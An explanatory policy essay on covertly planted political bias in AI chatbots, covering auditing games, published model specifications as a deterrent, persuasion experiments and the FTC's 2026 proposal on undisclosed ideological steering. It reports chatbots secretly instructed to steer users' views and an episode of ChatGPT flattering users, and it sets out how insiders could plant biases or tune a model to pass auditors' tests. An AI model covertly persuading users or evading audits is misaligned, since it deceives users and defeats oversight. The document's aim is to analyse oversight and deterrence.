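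Davies and Bearman list five things developers should report, including how readable a model's reasoning is, how well it matches what the model did, and whether qualified outsiders can see it in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each report some of these, but none reports all five. Developers have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. But outsiders who can't see it can't repeat the companies' measurements.

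### From auditing games to real companies

Researchers often warn that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. This is less of a problem for hidden political bias, because someone plants that too. Planting it can also leave evidence that an accident wouldn't, such as an edit log or a commissioned dataset.

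The way researchers plant behaviours may make them unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short, separate round of fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity. An owner who mixed the same examples into months of ordinary training might make the behaviour harder to detect. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an insider who knows which tests the auditors use can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

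Auditors in a game also know that there is something to find. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and an agent counts as successful even if only one of its ten guesses is correct. If the same agent investigated a model with no planted behaviour, all ten guesses would be wrong. If planted biases are rare, most of the chatbots that such a tool flags could have none, as with scores for slant. A document in the training data is better evidence because people can read it and judge for themselves.

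Even the best-run auditing games involve few cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which a single team of auditors examined ten models for signs that they were hiding their abilities. The researchers say that such games can show how methods fail but can't provide reliable detection rates. Several of their most promising techniques were tried only after the auditors knew the answers.

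The biggest difference between Anthropic's game and a real investigation is who supplies the evidence. The researchers who planted the aim in the game had no reason to cheat, so the data that auditors searched contained the answer. In a real investigation, the people who planted the bias could be the ones handing over the files. They could leave out a dataset, or hire an auditor who wouldn't ask for it. US law restricts financial auditors' conflicts of interest and lets regulators enforce those rules, but Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in early 2024.

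Much of the evidence for these tools also comes from one company, since Anthropic employees helped write both the AuditBench and adapter papers. But both teams released their models, so anyone can repeat the tests.

Davies and Bearman recommend placing evaluators inside developers or giving an independent verification body deeper access than the public has. Evaluators present during training could watch the company's records accumulate, which would make it harder for the company to remove a dataset from them later. Auditors who arrive after training could repeat a fine-tuning run with the files they receive and compare the resulting model with the public one. If their model treats the wealth tax evenly and the public one doesn't, the company has probably left something out of the files.

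## Publishing what a model is trained to do, and why that could deter hidden agendas

Auditors who arrive after training depend on the files the company hands over. In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed an earlier check, in which developers tell the public what they are training their models to do. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI's policy research team that April after losing hope that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but their TIME article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), set out what they agreed on.

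Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that developers announce major new capabilities when they first observe them, and publish both the goals they train models toward and their reasons for thinking the models safe. They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers. They cited OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution as examples of published training goals, and said that regulation, an industry standard or voluntary promises could make such documents normal.

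They gave three reasons for publishing training goals. People who can read what a company intended can tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or a choice. With more people reading the goals, someone is also more likely to notice a problem and get it fixed, as with open-source code. They thought the most important reason was that people have a democratic right to know which goals and principles guide systems that may be used throughout the economy and government.

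Deterring hidden agendas isn't on that list, but the argument for deterrence builds on being able to tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake or what the company intended. A company that has promised even-handed answers can't easily defend a slanted one as a matter of preference.

### Who publishes, and what the documents promise

OpenAI and Anthropic are still the main companies that publish what their models are trained to do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Lawfare also lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published a stand-alone document that shapes a model during training. It excludes Meta's acceptable-use policy, Google's app guidelines and xAI's system prompts, although a reader could assemble something similar for Google from several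 company documents. A use policy restricts customers and a system prompt instructs a finished model, so neither shows what the company rewarded during fine-tuning.

A company that doesn't publish a specification may still have one. In August 2025 a whistleblower gave Reuters a 200-page internal specification from Meta, according to the America First Policy Institute. It allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those sections only after journalists asked about them. The rules weren't about politics, but they suggest that companies will put things in internal documents that they wouldn't defend publicly.

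Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must not steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be fair in the eyes of people across the political spectrum, give balanced information on contested questions, and by default keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. If either company secretly trained its chatbot to dwell on job losses whenever someone asked about a wealth tax, it would break its own published rules.

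If the owner of the wealth-tax chatbot built it on another company's model, that company's promise might not cover the chatbot, and the owner may have made no promise at all. Businesses that use Claude can change some of its defaults, for instance to make a tool for practising one-sided debate. OpenAI's specification likewise ranks a business customer's instructions above the user's.

The best-known AI transparency laws don't require a public statement of a model's goals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most capable models can also sign an EU code of practice that commits them to describing how they intend a model to behave, but they give that description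 to officials, not the public. Disclosures under Trump's order on "woke AI" similarly go to the federal agency that buys the model.

The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to go further and make the largest developers publish their training objectives, the values they intend, their rules for different kinds of content, and any later changes that shape the model's answers. Each company would still choose where to set its "ideological dial", but it would have to tell the public. The institute is a conservative think tank worried about left-wing bias, yet its proposal closely resembles Ball and Kokotajlo's.

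### The argument for deterrence

Someone who plants a loyalty in a model has a career, money and perhaps freedom to lose. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a large enough expected penalty can therefore stop such a person from trying, whereas no penalty can deter a loyalty that training produces by accident. Applied to political bias at a company with a published specification, the argument has five premises:

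1. Planting a bias takes instructions, data or people.
2. These leave traces, such as edit histories, training files and employees' memories.
3. A published goal turns a departure from that goal into a breach.
4. Many people, inside and outside the company, may find the breach.
5. Exposure costs the owner more than the bias gains.

Suppose the bias is worth G to the owner, exposure would cost L, and the chance of exposure is p. On average the owner ends up with G − p × L, so planting the bias doesn't pay when

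p × L > G.

If n people could each reveal the bias, and each does so with probability q, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n. The chance of exposure is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Possible witnesses (n) | q = 0.5% | q = 2% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people reveal a planted political bias. But they show why large projects are hard to keep secret. Even if each person is 98% likely to keep quiet, a group of 200 will almost certainly include someone who doesn't.

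In the wealth-tax example, if the tax's failure would save the chatbot's owner $200 million and the bias makes failure five percentage points more likely, G is $10 million. If exposure would cost the owner $40 million, p has to be above 25% to deter the owner, which takes 15 witnesses at q = 2%. If exposure would cost only $12 million, it takes 89 witnesses. If it would cost less than $10 million, no number of witnesses is enough, because p can't be more than 100%.

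This assumes that the owner keeps the gain even after exposure, which is true if the story comes out after the vote. If it comes out beforehand and voters discount what the chatbot told them, the owner gets G only if the secret is kept, and the condition becomes p × L > (1 − p) × G. Exposure that cost the owner $5 million could then be a deterrent if there were 55 witnesses. A newspaper therefore does more to deter the owner by testing the chatbot before the referendum than by investigating afterwards.

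The formula also assumes that witnesses act independently, and in a company they often won't. An owner can give the work to loyal staff, or everyone may wait for someone else to speak. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody on the team would ever talk. With 200 witnesses, the probability of exposure is then about 69%, and adding more can't raise it above 70%. Dependence can also make exposure more likely, because one person who speaks up may encourage others.

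The weakest premise is probably that planting a bias involves many people. One person with permission to edit a system prompt can do it by adding a sentence, so n is one and p is 2%. Companies can change this by requiring several people to approve each edit. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends such approval to prevent tampering, but the requirement also creates witnesses. An owner who controls the company could waive the rule, though staff might notice the waiver.

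Users are another large group of possible witnesses. If 500,000 users each had a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the bias, p would be over 99%. But an individual user has no chance of recognising a bias that shows only across hundreds of matched answers, so exposing that kind of bias depends more on systematic testers than on the number of users.

Publishing a specification could raise q, because an employee who finds a strange instruction to raters can compare it with the specification and show both to a journalist. With ten witnesses, raising q from 2% to 5% would more than double the chance of exposure. Publication could also raise L, since the company would have broken a public promise in addition to slanting its answers, and in some countries a false promise may bring legal penalties.

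A specification would also help settle arguments that now depend on how people interpret a remark's tone. In April 2025, critics accused Trump's team of using ChatGPT to calculate tariffs, and the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI make the model favour better ones. Sam Altman thanked Graham for the "feature request" and said the company would do it. The America First Policy Institute presents this as evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. The exchange reads much more like a joke, and it doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything. But if ChatGPT's answers on tariffs did shift to one side, critics could cite the specification's rule against steering, and OpenAI would have to explain the shift or fix it.

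### How much a covert bias gains

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives the most realistic estimate of the gain from a hidden agenda. In this November 2026 experiment, a chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla chose this policy partly because AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it and few Americans hold firm views on it. They treated support for payments of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the result 1 percentage point toward the chatbot's side, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points.

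The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero on this measure. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect. The 21 points may overstate what an owner would gain from open persuasion, because the researchers measured opinions right after the conversation and some of the change could have faded later.

The covert effort often failed to reach users. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of participants had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

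Even the participants who heard the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be too weak to persuade. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

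An owner who wanted more influence would have to push harder, and people would notice. The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the covert version, but also about 12 times as obvious. It raised participants' ratings of whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the covert version. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an owner can't increase G without also increasing p.

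It may not hold when users raise the subject themselves, as many would before a referendum. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

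That is closer to what the owner of the wealth-tax chatbot could do. If opinions followed a bell curve and voters were evenly split, a shift of 0.168 would move about 6.7% of the people who discussed the tax with the chatbot to the other side. If one voter in five used the chatbot and a quarter of those asked about the tax, this would be roughly 0.3% of all voters. The bias would matter only in a very close vote, but trying it would cost the owner almost nothing.

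Effects were also larger in other experiments in which people had to engage with a political subject. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to play a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants submitted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and revised it. They didn't know that some of the chatbots had instructions to be liberal or conservative.

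On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Noticing the bias didn't reduce its influence, although people who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. The study used GPT-3.5, and newer models might be more persuasive or more cautious. Participants also had to have at least three exchanges with the chatbot, and nearly half asked for its opinion on the budget, so they were far more open to political advice than someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

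The bias can be even harder to notice when AI helps people write, and it can still change their views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with more than 2,500 people, some of whom wrote short essays with a biased autocomplete tool. On questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, these participants' views moved almost half a point toward the tool's side on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who got AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

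An owner may not need to make the model argue for a position to sway users. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events can influence users' political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone.

The gap between the basic-income experiment and the larger results comes mostly from how often people discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who had 20 conversations a week would discuss elections about once every ten weeks. People who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

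Persuasive ability alone is therefore weak evidence about G. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

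Kokotajlo made a related admission in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the 2024 proposal. In 2021 he had predicted widespread AI propaganda and censorship by the mid-2020s. He said he had been right about what was technically possible but wrong to assume that people in power would promptly do it. Perhaps they thought the gain too small or hadn't got round to it. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence about hidden bias, though, because successfully hidden bias would go unnoticed.

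### What exposure costs

Users could see the problem with Google's Gemini image generator without an audit. In February 2024, besides the racially diverse Nazi soldiers, it drew the American Founding Fathers as black women and refused to draw white people, according to the America First Policy Institute. Users shared the pictures widely, so the probability of detection, p, was close to 100%. Google apologised and stopped the tool from generating images of people within three weeks of its launch. It said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense.

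Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 4% on 26 February, cutting its market value by roughly $90 billion. Some of the fall may have reflected doubts about whether Google could compete in AI, and the shares were back above their earlier price within a month. The political damage lasted longer. Trump's 2025 order cited the altered historical figures as an example of biased AI, without naming Google, and the America First Policy Institute uses them to argue for mandatory disclosure.

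The episode suggests that exposure can hurt a large company, but it is an imperfect test of the deterrence argument. Google probably didn't intend those particular pictures, and it hadn't published a specification that they could violate. The pictures were also absurd enough that people of very different politics could agree something had gone wrong. If a chatbot kept mentioning job losses, people could keep arguing about whether it was biased, so exposure would probably hurt the company behind it less.

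Losing users is the more ordinary penalty, and the evidence on it is mixed. In the basic-income experiment, participants given the covertly biased chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or to continue using it (by 0.11 standard deviations each). But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and didn't use it significantly less during the eight weeks. They were being paid to use it, which may explain why they kept using it despite their stated reluctance.

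Exposure can also reduce the gain from any bias that remains, because people can be harder to persuade when they think a model is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. One version of this message also included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party and facts about Altman's donations or statements.

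Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception. With the stronger warning, 22.1% did. The average change in opinion was 28% smaller, so nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained despite an explicit warning moments before the conversation. Participants who saw the warning wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

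A general caution that AI can be biased made no measurable difference, and a disclaimer didn't protect people in the autocomplete experiments either. Few users will read a model specification, so publishing one probably won't protect them directly. It's more likely to help by giving journalists and researchers grounds for a specific accusation that users hear about.

Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced just as much, which seems to contradict this. But DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned a warning that named the opposing party, while Fisher's team looked at people who noticed a bias for themselves. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

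### Vague, false and incomplete specifications

A company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a document too vague to breach. The owner of the wealth-tax chatbot could promise "balanced answers on contested questions", then decide that economists had settled the question of job losses and that no balance was required. The America First Policy Institute complains that even the published specifications lack the detail needed to check a model's behaviour against its developer's intentions.

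Worked examples can make a specification less open to interpretation. A specification might include a question about a tax, with one acceptable answer, one that breaks the rule, and an explanation of why. Outsiders could then ask the model similar questions and compare its answers with the examples. No set of examples can cover every political subject, but if the model followed the rule on one tax and not on another, the company would at least have to explain the difference.

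A false specification is harder to deal with, because a company could publish one specification and train on another, and black-box access wouldn't show which one it had used. xAI's published prompts omitted, perhaps by accident, at least one line that Grok had received. Publishing a false specification is risky for the company because every employee who works from the real one can see the discrepancy, but that helps only if the real one circulates widely. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast with Ball and Kokotajlo, supported their proposal but doubted that companies would consistently follow such rules in good faith, and he also wanted mandatory third-party testing.

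Even when outsiders find a breach, the company can call it an accident. Such accidents do happen, as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 showed. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* raises the concern that if models often develop loyalties by accident, a deliberate one becomes less incriminating. This weakens deterrence considerably. If 200 witnesses give a 98% chance that someone finds the bias, but there is only a 30% chance that the public then accepts it was deliberate, the chance of both is about 29%.

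If a model violates its published specification, the company can't defend the behaviour as its policy. It has to say that something went wrong, and people can then ask for the records that would show what. The specification alone can't show who changed the model or why.

Companies can also publish accurate documents and withhold the one that would reveal a bias. An owner who wanted to bias the model against the wealth tax could leave its published constitution unchanged and alter the instructions to raters. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, treats disclosing a specification and disclosing how the model was trained as separate kinds of transparency. A specification shows what a company wants, while the instructions to raters and the reward model that learns from their choices would show whether the company trained for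 it. The essay notes that most drawbacks of disclosure concern competition between companies, which gives them a legitimate reason to withhold some details but also an excuse to withhold others.

Openness in one area doesn't reliably predict openness in another. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of 13 companies submitted their own transparency reports, including Google and Meta, which publish no detailed specification. The researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, which does publish a detailed specification.

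Selective disclosure is riskier for the company when the published document has final authority over other instructions and a public version history. Lawfare's definition of an AI constitution includes this authority, so a secret instruction that conflicts with the constitution breaches it, wherever the company puts the instruction. OpenAI keeps a public version history for its Model Spec, so readers could easily spot an amendment that created an exception for tax policy ten weeks before a referendum. But the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's usage policy overrides the Model Spec when the two conflict, so readers have to monitor both.

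### Owners with nothing to hide

Disclosure can't shame an owner who is proud of the bias. If the wealth-tax chatbot's specification said that it would argue against the tax, the owner would have kept every promise. The bias would no longer be hidden, so reporters could mention it whenever they quoted the chatbot, and the results from DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that supporters of the tax would be somewhat harder to persuade once they knew. But someone who had never heard of the specification would be just as exposed to the bias as before.

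Some customers may even want the bias. The America First Policy Institute expects people to abandon a company once they learn it steers its models toward a political objective, but people who share the objective could become customers. If exposure cost the wealth-tax owner $40 million in lost business and brought in $35 million from new subscribers who hate the tax, L would be $5 million, less than the bias was worth. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only warnings about a bias against the participant's own party, so their experiment can't show whether people trust a chatbot more when they learn it is biased toward their party.

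They did find that the warnings reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between the two. A company that sells to both parties' supporters, to businesses and to governments of either party would therefore risk offending a large share of its customers whichever way it leaned. A partisan network selling a chatbot to its own followers would have little to lose, and so would a rich owner who cares more about the referendum than the business.

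## The US proposal to treat undisclosed ideological steering as deception

The threat of a government investigation may deter an owner who doesn't mind losing customers. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed treating some hidden political bias much like false advertising. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could break the law by steering its AI system toward ideological aims without telling users.

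In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to write the statement as part of a campaign against state AI laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) notes that it came out almost four months late and that the FTC no longer has any commissioners from the opposing party. The vote to issue it was 2-0. A policy statement explains how the FTC interprets existing law. It doesn't create a new rule, and the agency would still have to persuade a court that its interpretation is right.

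### From advertising claims to hidden aims

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. To win a case, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and important enough to affect the consumer's choice. Implied claims and half-truths count, and misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough, according to *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

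The FTC argues that AI companies have all made roughly the same claim, that their systems try to give users the best answer to whatever they asked. It quotes marketing such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and adds that anyone who sells AI as a tool for solving problems makes this claim implicitly. In the FTC's view, users therefore have no reason to expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026).

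Ordinary mistakes don't break this promise. The FTC treats hallucinations, falsehoods that models make up, as a technical limit, although a company that misrepresented how often they occur could still be liable. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that developers balance accuracy with other goals, such as brevity, and that users may want inaccurate answers, for example in fiction. The FTC is targeting companies that deliberately design a system to pursue some other aim. This distinction between mistakes and deliberate design is close to the one between slant and hidden political bias. It seems like the right one for a regulator to use, since a model that picks up a lean by accident doesn't break the company's promise.

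Some cases fall between deliberate and accidental bias. Google tuned its image generator on purpose but probably didn't intend the pictures that caused the trouble. The FTC's example is a hypothetical developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. That case is similar to Google's, except that the developer intended the false results.

A company can avoid liability by telling users about its aims. The FTC would not accept a sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the aim is from what users would expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the disclosure has to be. The FTC doesn't specify what wording would be enough.

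### Two chatbots with opposite aims

Suppose the owner of the wealth-tax chatbot tells its raters to prefer answers that dwell on investors leaving the country. A rival that wants the tax to pass tells its raters to prefer answers that dwell on inequality and omit any estimate of how much money would leave. Both companies advertise "straight answers, no agenda".

Under the FTC's test, both have probably deceived their users. Each made a specific claim about its product and then designed the product to do something else. A reasonable person could believe the claim, and someone who wanted help deciding how to vote might well have picked another chatbot if they had known how this one was designed. This applies even if every sentence in the answers is true, because the false claim is in the advertisement.

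The rival company could keep using its chatbot to campaign for the tax if it disclosed this in a notice above every answer. The first owner would still be liable if it made the same admission in clause 14 of its terms of service. If neither company had advertised anything about agendas or accuracy, the FTC would have to rely on the promise it thinks every AI company implicitly makes, and its case would be much weaker.

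The test applies equally to both companies, but the FTC's examples concern "equity", historical injustices and, in a passage that the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes from a government fact sheet, "left-wing ideology". An investigator who used these examples as a guide would notice steering in the rival's chatbot sooner than in the owner's.

Grok would be a good test of whether the FTC applies its theory evenly. xAI advertised Grok as truth-seeking, but its July 2025 system prompts moved many of its answers to the right. xAI could reply that it had published the prompts on GitHub and that Musk had announced the change. But most users never look at GitHub, so this probably isn't the prominent disclosure the FTC describes. xAI could also argue that some answers moved left, so it wasn't pursuing a consistent agenda.

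### Evidence that only the company has

Outsiders could help the FTC with much of a case, but not with the most important part.

| What the FTC would have to show | What outsiders could supply | What the FTC could demand |
|---|---|---|
| A claim, stated or implied | Advertisements, a published specification | Market research on how customers understood them |
| A design that departs from the claim | Matched questions, a sudden shift in answers | Instructions to raters, training examples, prompt edit logs, staff messages |
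| Reasonable users likely to be misled | Surveys | Complaints and the company's own surveys |
| An effect on users' choices | Experiments with biased chatbots | Records of why customers join or leave |

BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes two ways for the FTC to compel evidence. A Section 6(b) order can require companies to answer detailed questions, even if the FTC doesn't suspect them of anything. A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena and can cover documents and testimony. The FTC could have used either to ask xAI for the edit logs and messages that would show whether an employee really acted alone in February and May 2025.

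The FTC wouldn't have to prove why a company steered its chatbot, which helps because the motive could be money, politics or pleasing a government. But it would have to show that the steering was part of the design. Slant scores are weak evidence of that, but a narrow lean that appeared at a convenient time would be a good reason to request the company's records. The instructions to raters could then settle whether the steering was designed.

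In the deterrence formula, this makes exposure more likely, because an employee who would never call a journalist might still answer truthfully under oath. It may not make exposure much more damaging to the company, because for a first offence under Section 5 the FTC usually gets an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. Investigations are also normally confidential and can take years, so the voters in the wealth-tax referendum would almost certainly learn of the bias after they had voted.

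### The attack on Colorado's law

Trump's order to the FTC was mostly about state law. It claimed that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act might "force AI models to produce false results". The original Act required measures against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people, for example over jobs or loans. Colorado had replaced the Act before the FTC published its proposal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the new version to 14 May 2026, and Moriarty explains that it holds AI systems to existing civil rights laws.

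The FTC also objects to the new version because AI companies can still be liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. A developer might respond by altering the model's answers without saying so. The FTC says that obeying a state law would be no defence, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

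The argument that federal law overrides state AI laws is the weakest part of the proposal. A developer could comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC's rules by telling users what it had changed. ICLE, which also dislikes differing state rules, knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* notes that courts presume state laws survive unless Congress clearly meant to override them. Moriarty thinks FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson hardly tried to make the argument. Ferguson had called one version of it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was a lawyer for the state of Virginia.

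The FTC also assumes that a model becomes less accurate when developers reduce discrimination. NCLC, a group of consumer lawyers, disputes this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. For example, a hiring tool that marks down graduates of women's colleges may predict job performance better without that penalty. In other cases there could be a trade-off, which users would have good reason to want to know about.

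### Whether an unaltered model exists

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), which campaign for civil liberties and open technology, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that there is no "unaltered" baseline for a developer to return to, because a model fresh from pretraining is unsuitable for most practical tasks and making it useful requires choosing how it should answer. They say that accuracy is a clear idea for a system that reads medical scans but less clear for one that ranks job applicants. They call the idea "incoherent" for a language model as a whole, and compare it to asking whether a search engine's ranking is accurate.

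The groups also argue that the First Amendment protects these design choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them, and that the government may not decide on "the right balance of private expression". The groups compare the proposal to the FTC telling newspapers to drop their ideological aims or print a prominent warning about them. They also object to the warning because it would make a company say that its own values conflict with accuracy, whereas the government can normally compel only "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures. ACLU (2026) makes a similar argument and treats OpenAI's Model Spec as an example of editorial decisions.

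The groups are probably right about the baseline, since Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most models even before fine-tuning.

Moriarty, who once advised a Democratic FTC chair and has little sympathy for the proposal, offers the best reply. The FTC's legal theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' output. A company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, provided it doesn't claim otherwise. On this reading, the FTC could compare the company's instructions with its promises and wouldn't need a neutral model for comparison. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer the free speech objection in the same way, by saying that it is acting against misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

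This reply works well for the two invented companies, which both promised to have no agenda, but much less well when the promise is only implied. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the policy group TechFreedom, points out that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are what the FTC itself calls puffery, exaggeration that no sensible customer takes literally. If the FTC infers from such slogans that every company has promised undistorted answers, it faces the baseline problem again, because it has to decide what an undistorted answer about a wealth tax would be.

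The proposal also needs evidence that users understand the slogans that way. The three groups say that it cites no survey or complaint data, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) mentions only a claim that users skip fact-checking more than 90% of the time. That would show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think the companies promised. Moriarty adds that in an older case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC refused to treat silence about a danger as deception because it feared expanding the concept "virtually without limits".

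ICLE thinks the case is weaker still because OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gab and xAI all warn users that answers may be inaccurate. But a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose that a company is deliberately aiming for something other than a good answer.

If the FTC sued only over explicit promises, a company that published a detailed specification would face more legal risk than one that published nothing, because the FTC could enforce the specification. Lawyers might then advise their clients to make fewer promises, which would undo some of the benefit of publishing training goals. A legal duty to publish, like the one the America First Policy Institute wants from Congress, would avoid this problem.

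The three groups would accept some of this. They think courts might uphold a duty to publish system prompts, because the text already exists and the company wouldn't have to admit to any ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They are also open to standard "model cards", short factual summaries of how a developer built and tested a model. They say test scores might follow once researchers agree on good tests. So the FTC and its critics are closer on disclosure than on anything else, although neither a prompt nor a model card would reveal the instructions to raters.

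A workable definition of neutrality would also narrow the dispute. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes two conditions, one of which is that as many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective. Researchers could check this with a survey. If a company adopted and advertised such a definition, the FTC could hold the company to it without having to choose one itself.

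### R Street's case for leaving it alone

Some of the FTC's critics are on the right, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, though it agrees with the FTC about state laws. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), by Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer, counts more than 1,800 AI-related laws pending across the US, most of them in the states. Companies generally can't build a separate version of a model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to write a national framework and the FTC to concentrate on state laws that restrain interstate trade.

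They regard the rest of the statement as a "Pandora's Box" and write that Section 5 is "not a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing". They also question whether the FTC could prove deception from a system's ideological design or output, given how the law treats consumers' expectations, according to ICLE's *Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry Cited in R Street Comments*. The libertarian Cato Institute likewise welcomed the FTC's concern about state laws and urged it to use Section 5 with restraint.

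The FTC can reply that it already brings narrower cases of this kind. It has acted against Workado over the claimed accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, DoNotPay over its claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Evolv over its claims about AI weapons screening. None of these cases required an opinion about politics. A case against a company that advertised "no agenda" and then told its raters to campaign against a tax would be similar. ICLE, which wants the statement heavily revised, accepts that the FTC may bring careful cases about false marketing claims.

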